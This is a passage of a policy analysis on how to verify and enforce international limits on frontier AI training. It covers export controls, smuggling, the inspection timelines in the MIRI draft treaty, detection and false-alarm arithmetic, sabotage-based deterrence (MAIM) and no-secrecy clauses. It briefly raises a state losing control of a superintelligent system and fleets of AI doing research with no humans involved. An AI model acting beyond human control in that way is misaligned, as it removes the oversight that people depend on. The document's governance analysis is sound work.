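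The agreement would affect few products, since advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. It would also need few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps of production. Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and separate supply chains, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent having to qualify. China would have a way to earn back the chips it had lost, though Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely.

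Events since 2024 have weakened the proposal. Belfield called smuggling relatively small, but Epoch AI now attributes about a third of China's computing power to it. China has also turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell, so the threat to withhold them is somewhat weaker. Belfield argues that stockpiles soon go out of date, which is true for a country trying to stay at the frontier. But as algorithms improve, old chips can reach a given level of dangerous capability with less computation each year. The registry and audits still seem worth having, even if withholding chips as a penalty doesn't work on China.

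### An international monopoly

States could allow only one developer instead of policing many. American officials considered this for nuclear energy in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that inspecting rival national programs offered "no prospect of security", so it proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The Soviet Union rejected a later version, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

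A monopoly makes violations easier to recognize. If only one authority is allowed to enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant is illegal, and inspectors don't need to work out what it is for. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect a monopoly on advanced AI to need less intrusive monitoring, though countries would give up some sovereignty.

The advantage is smaller for AI, because private companies would still run large data centers to serve their customers. Inspectors would have to check that nobody was secretly training a model there, which is the same hard problem as before. The authority could avoid this problem by owning every large cluster, but it would then control much of the world's computing industry. Thieves would also know where to find the best model weights.

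Belfield suggests a more modest version, in which the United States, its allies and their companies pool their frontier training in one project. This might be safer than several companies racing one another, but it would exclude China and give it a strong reason to build a rival project. A true monopoly would require the United States and China to share control of the most valuable technology either has, and if they trusted each other enough to do that, they could probably rely on inspections instead.

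But the alternatives have poor precedents too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of great powers limiting the development of a powerful weapon for which they had no substitute. They think it is too early to say whether nonproliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is most feasible.

### Do export controls make chips harder to count?

Export controls keep chips away from potential secret projects, but they also give people a reason to hide the chips they have. The evidence for the first effect is good. China has far less computing power than the United States, and its own factories can't yet make up the difference. Without the controls, Chinese companies would presumably have bought many more chips.

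Tighter export restrictions also appear to increase smuggling. After the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, smugglers reportedly moved over $1 billion of AI chips in about three months. Gray-market demand seemed to fall after the government lifted the restriction. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because of the tighter rules. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from newer, faster chips.

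If the United States had sold chips freely, and China had bought 5 million H100-equivalents and hidden 5% of them, the hidden stock would have been 250,000, well below the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. But China would have had about two and a half times as much computing power as it actually had at the end of 2025. This gives people who mainly fear uncounted chips a reason to doubt the export controls, though those who mainly fear China's total computing power should prefer them.

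Smuggled chips aren't necessarily used in secret projects, though. Selling them is legal in China, and many are probably in ordinary company data centers. They are missing from American records, but the Chinese government could find and declare many of them.

Separate supply chains are a longer-lasting problem, because the American government has no access to Huawei's production records. The export controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and removing them may not reverse that, since Beijing restricted H200 imports after Washington had allowed them. Chinese chips can still be detected once they are in a large building. Epoch AI was able to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site from outside.

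The November rule on remote access may have a worse effect on monitoring. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay in a third country, with a provider that knows who is paying. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without rules that make providers identify their customers. If licenses cut off those rentals, some of the demand will move to smuggled or Chinese-made chips. Providers can be unreliable sources of information about their customers, though, as the suspicions about Megaspeed suggest.

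It would make sense to keep the export controls until China agreed to a count of its chips, then relax them for chips at declared sites. Relaxing them first would give China more computing power without a promise to account for it. But the offer would have to include something besides chips, because Beijing has already left 600,000 of them waiting in Hong Kong.

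## Judging suspected breaches and responding to them

Export controls apply to a whole country, whether or not it has broken a promise. An agreement also needs a way to handle a particular suspected breach, such as a warehouse that uses 30 megawatts and that its government hasn't declared. Someone has to ask about the warehouse, inspect it, decide whether it is a breach and respond, ideally before the people there finish training a model.

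### From a suspicion to a finding

The MIRI draft has a fairly complete procedure, which Scher and colleagues borrowed largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Any party asks the suspected party and informs the Executive Council | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Request for records | The Council asks for more information, and the technical body compiles documents | No deadline |
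| Challenge inspection | A party or the Council proposes it, and the Council approves it by consensus | The host must open the site within 24 hours of the decision |
| Finding | The Council | No deadline |
| Response | The Council, or a party acting alone | No deadline |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, members should likewise try to clear up doubts among themselves, but they keep the right to request an inspection. A member has ten days to explain itself, twice as long as under the MIRI draft. Inspectors can move quickly if they already have staff and money. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the convention's inspectors can set out within 24 hours to investigate an alleged use of chemical weapons.

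If the Council takes five days to approve an inspection, the inspectors spend five days at the site, and the Council takes another five to reach a finding, the procedure lasts 21 days, including five days for the explanation and one for access. In that time, 20,000 hidden H100s could complete 29% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 could finish one and start another. The MIRI draft's limit is 10^24 FLOP, which 20,000 chips would pass in under 18 hours, before the other government had to acknowledge the question.

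One remedy would be to switch off the suspected chips until the Council decides. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has such a rule for declared sites where inspectors can't verify how the chips are used. Extending it to suspected sites would keep a violator from making progress while the Council decides, but it would also let a government shut down a rival's legitimate work for three weeks just by accusing it.

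A bigger problem is that the United States and China could each veto inspections of themselves. The earlier version avoided this by having a 15-member Council decide by majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting an inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and invites a request in return. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by giving both governments everything the technical body learns, so each can reach its own conclusion.

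If the Council approves an inspection, officials may watch the site during the 24 hours before the inspection begins and search anyone who leaves. Twenty thousand H100s fill about 2,500 ordinary servers, which would be hard to remove unnoticed. But the staff could erase their records or send the model's weights elsewhere over the network. Inspectors would therefore find it much easier to establish that the chips existed than to find out what the chips had computed.

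### How much doubt is acceptable

Better instruments don't settle whether an agreement is "adequately" verifiable, and Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification helps explain why. In Daley's summary of her argument, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have known limits and false alarms have measurable rates. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. A government that thinks one secret project could end the world will want far more certainty than one that fears losing a few months' lead, even if both accept the same technical evidence.

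Negotiators can still make that judgment before a crisis. They need to agree on the smallest hidden project that monitors must be able to find, how likely monitors must be to find it, and how soon. The three numbers only make sense together. Suppose monitors would find 90% of hidden projects within a year, and are equally likely to find one at any time. The table shows how often they would find one during a run of 10^26 FLOP, and how often they would find it early enough to complete the 21-day procedure.

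| Hidden H100s | Length of the run | Found before the run ends | Found at least 21 days before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 146 days | 60% | 54% |
| 20,000 | 73 days | 37% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 15 days | 9% | 0% |

In practice, monitors would probably spot the largest cluster sooner than the others, but a system that its designers could honestly call 90% effective might still give too little warning of the most powerful projects. Daley makes the same point about timing, arguing that if monitors discover a run only after its owner has trained and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning".

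Daley also wants negotiators to agree on how to add up a training run spread over several sites, and how to decide when better algorithms have made the size limit obsolete. Opponents could exploit these questions, as they did in the test-ban debate. Daley therefore proposes testing the alleged weaknesses under assumptions agreed in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trusted could run the sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions and their margins of error. That would at least make it harder to reopen the same technical argument whenever a deal came close, though the two governments would first have to find people they both trusted.

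### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could hold a large cluster, and two of them contain hidden projects. Analysts look for suspicious power use, deliveries and hiring. They flag 90% of the hidden projects but also 5% of the other buildings. They then ask the owners of flagged buildings for an explanation and records. This second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it.

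| | Buildings | Flagged by analysts | Still suspicious after the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden projects | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Innocent buildings | 998 | 49.9 | 2.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | – | 3.5% | 39% |

About 28 of every 29 buildings the analysts flag are false alarms, even though their method is quite good. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If inspectors picked 20 of the roughly 52 flagged buildings at random, they would have a 58% chance of reaching at least one hidden project. Asking questions first narrows the list to about four buildings, all of which inspectors could visit within a month or so. However, the two checks together miss 19% of hidden projects, compared with 10% for the analysts' check alone.

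A dishonest owner would forge the records, so the second check would probably catch fewer real projects than it does here. A cheating government could also plant false clues to use up its rival's inspections. The limit of 20 inspections is still sensible, because governments would be tempted to request them just to see inside each other's buildings.

Innocent explanations can be hard to recognize from abroad. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service and American officials conclude that it is racing toward superintelligence. If they ordered sabotage on that basis, China might retaliate. In the numerical example, a government that attacked any building still suspicious after both checks would hit an innocent one 61% of the time.

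### What the other parties could do

| Response | Speed | Effect on the hidden project | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Days | None directly, though it may prompt staff and suppliers to talk | May reveal how the accuser found out |
| Suspended access to chips | Months before shortages appear | None on chips already installed | Weak against a country that makes its own |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Usually too slow | Costly for both sides |
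| Release from obligations | Immediate | None, but lets others try to keep up | May restart the race |
| Sabotage | Days, if prepared | Delay | Retaliation, or damage to the wrong target |
| Force | Hours or days, if prepared | Destroys the chips but not copies of the weights | War |

The responses that could stop a training run in time are the dangerous ones. The others work mainly by threatening a government with losses after the project has finished. To deter a project that has a 28% chance of being caught in time, the threatened loss would have to be about 2.6 times what the cheater hopes to gain. A few months without new chips probably wouldn't be enough if the prize were a lasting military advantage.

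Daley suggests first inspecting more closely or suspending the market access that the parties had granted each other. Suspension is useful because a government can restore access once the other side cooperates. Releasing the injured party from its obligations is harder to reverse, since nobody can untrain a model. Negotiators could contain the damage by letting that party exceed its limits only by the amount of computation the cheater had hidden.

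### The MIRI draft's enforcement ladder

Scher and colleagues regard superintelligence built anywhere as a threat to everyone's life, so their list of responses continues well past sanctions. If the Council finds a violation, it can:

1. require more monitoring or restrict the party's AI work
2. make the party give up hardware
3. call for sanctions
4. recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on data centers.

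Protective Actions are meant to be a last resort. Except in an emergency, other measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. An attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Council would review it. In the earlier version, a member that leaves the agreement remains a possible target.

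Scher and colleagues say that treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. They prefer to state them in the agreement because a clear threat deters better, and because the text can then limit the use of force. They hope governments will wait for the Council's ruling because the deadlines are short, but acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

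Oddly, the Council needs a consensus to send inspectors, but any member with "credible evidence" may attack without the Council's approval. If the Council still consisted of only two governments, the attacker could also block a finding that it had acted wrongly. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet (a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges), the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. All of these targets were in countries without nuclear weapons. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to honor a promise not to respond if the other bombed its data centers.

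The legal basis is also disputable. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Few lawyers would readily call a training run an armed attack, though the members of a treaty could agree to treat it as one among themselves.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that powerful states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not a treaty allows it. If only one state had superintelligence, it might be able to dominate all the others or might lose control of the system, and its rivals couldn't rely on its assurances. They propose using the threat of sabotage as a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). No government would make a bid for dominance, because each would expect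 its rivals to disable any project that seemed to be one.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) emphasizes measures that would make MAIM less volatile. Governments would discuss their red lines, respond in steps starting with minor sabotage, and avoid protecting their data centers so heavily that they alarmed rivals. They could add inspections later. The clearest red line would be a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement.

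MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this red line comes too late and that other countries can't monitor it. AI takes over research gradually, so no single day stands out as the time to attack. Sabotage might also achieve little. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and a developer could restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. The essay proposes drawing the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers.

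Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a vague red line can still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit is. But a country that would notice its power grid going down might not notice that a foreign laboratory had stopped needing its human researchers. METR struggled to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research even with the company's help.

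In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a government that gives up its AI program to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that continues and is sabotaged. In the deterrence condition, this makes the extra loss from being caught close to zero, so even a high chance of detection would be unlikely to deter cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. They also say that the threat of sabotage can push the racer toward safer methods. These are real benefits, but they would slow a race more than prevent one.

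Critics worry most about escalation. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

AI Frontiers also describes a possible spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to success, and so considers attacking first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that such a standoff is stable only if each side can both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that governments already have reasons to prepare sabotage, but that doesn't show that announcing the threat makes the situation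 safer.

How governments respond to a suspected breach depends largely on how decisive they expect AI to be. James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even very advanced AI would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a rival's secret project is seldom worth a war. Karl Mueller cautions in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so they could still attack if they mistakenly feared losing their nuclear deterrent.

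### When concealment is itself the breach

If an agreement limits only training, an accuser has to show what the hidden chips computed, which is what inspectors are least likely to establish. The owner can say the chips were being used to answer customers' questions. A commitment not to run secret projects lets the parties respond to a large undeclared project before they know its purpose.

The illustrative clause doesn't quite achieve this, because an owner could still deny that the chips were used for general-purpose AI. Drafters could fix this by presuming that any undeclared group of more than 400 H100-equivalents belongs to a covered project unless its owner shows otherwise. *If Anyone Builds It* has a stronger presumption, under which unauthorized development above the treaty's training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. That goes too far for a promise about secrecy,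 because a missing declaration could become grounds for an air strike.

The promise also gives monitors more time. Suppose a government installs 20,000 hidden chips over six months, using them as they arrive, and then begins its 73-day run. It would pass 400 chips within four days and be in breach from then on. With the same monitors as before, the chance of discovering the breach at least 21 days before the run ends rises from 28% to 77%. This assumes the monitors are as likely to notice the site during installation as during training, which may be optimistic for the first few hundred chips.

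An early breach also allows a mild response, in which the other parties ask the government to declare the site and let inspectors in. An honest government would lose fairly little by agreeing. A refusal would be a much better reason for sanctions than unusual electricity use.

One objection to the presumption is that it punishes innocent secrecy. A company may be hiding a product from competitors, a bank may have bought used chips without knowing the rules, and an army may want to keep a site's location from its enemy. Each would have to prove its innocence, perhaps by revealing information it had good reason to protect. Confidential declarations would help the company, and a period for correcting mistakes would help the bank.

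If parties could always escape punishment by declaring a secret project after someone found it, they would risk nothing by hiding one. The penalty should therefore grow with the number of chips and the months they went undeclared, and be heaviest if the party forged records or disguised buildings. A party that declares a small cluster late could go unpunished.

The army's complaint is harder to answer, especially if its rivals are threatening sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to make those programs harder to attack by "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making the AI industry more resilient over restricting its progress. A country could add backup power and spare capacity without breaking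 a no-secrecy commitment, but hiding data centers would break it.

India and Pakistan found a partial way around this problem. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and each January they exchange lists of the protected sites. An AI agreement could similarly protect declared data centers, giving their owners a reason to declare them. Supporters of MAIM would object, since their plan depends on keeping those data centers vulnerable. The protection would also rule out force against a government that declared a project and then openly used it to build something catastrophic.
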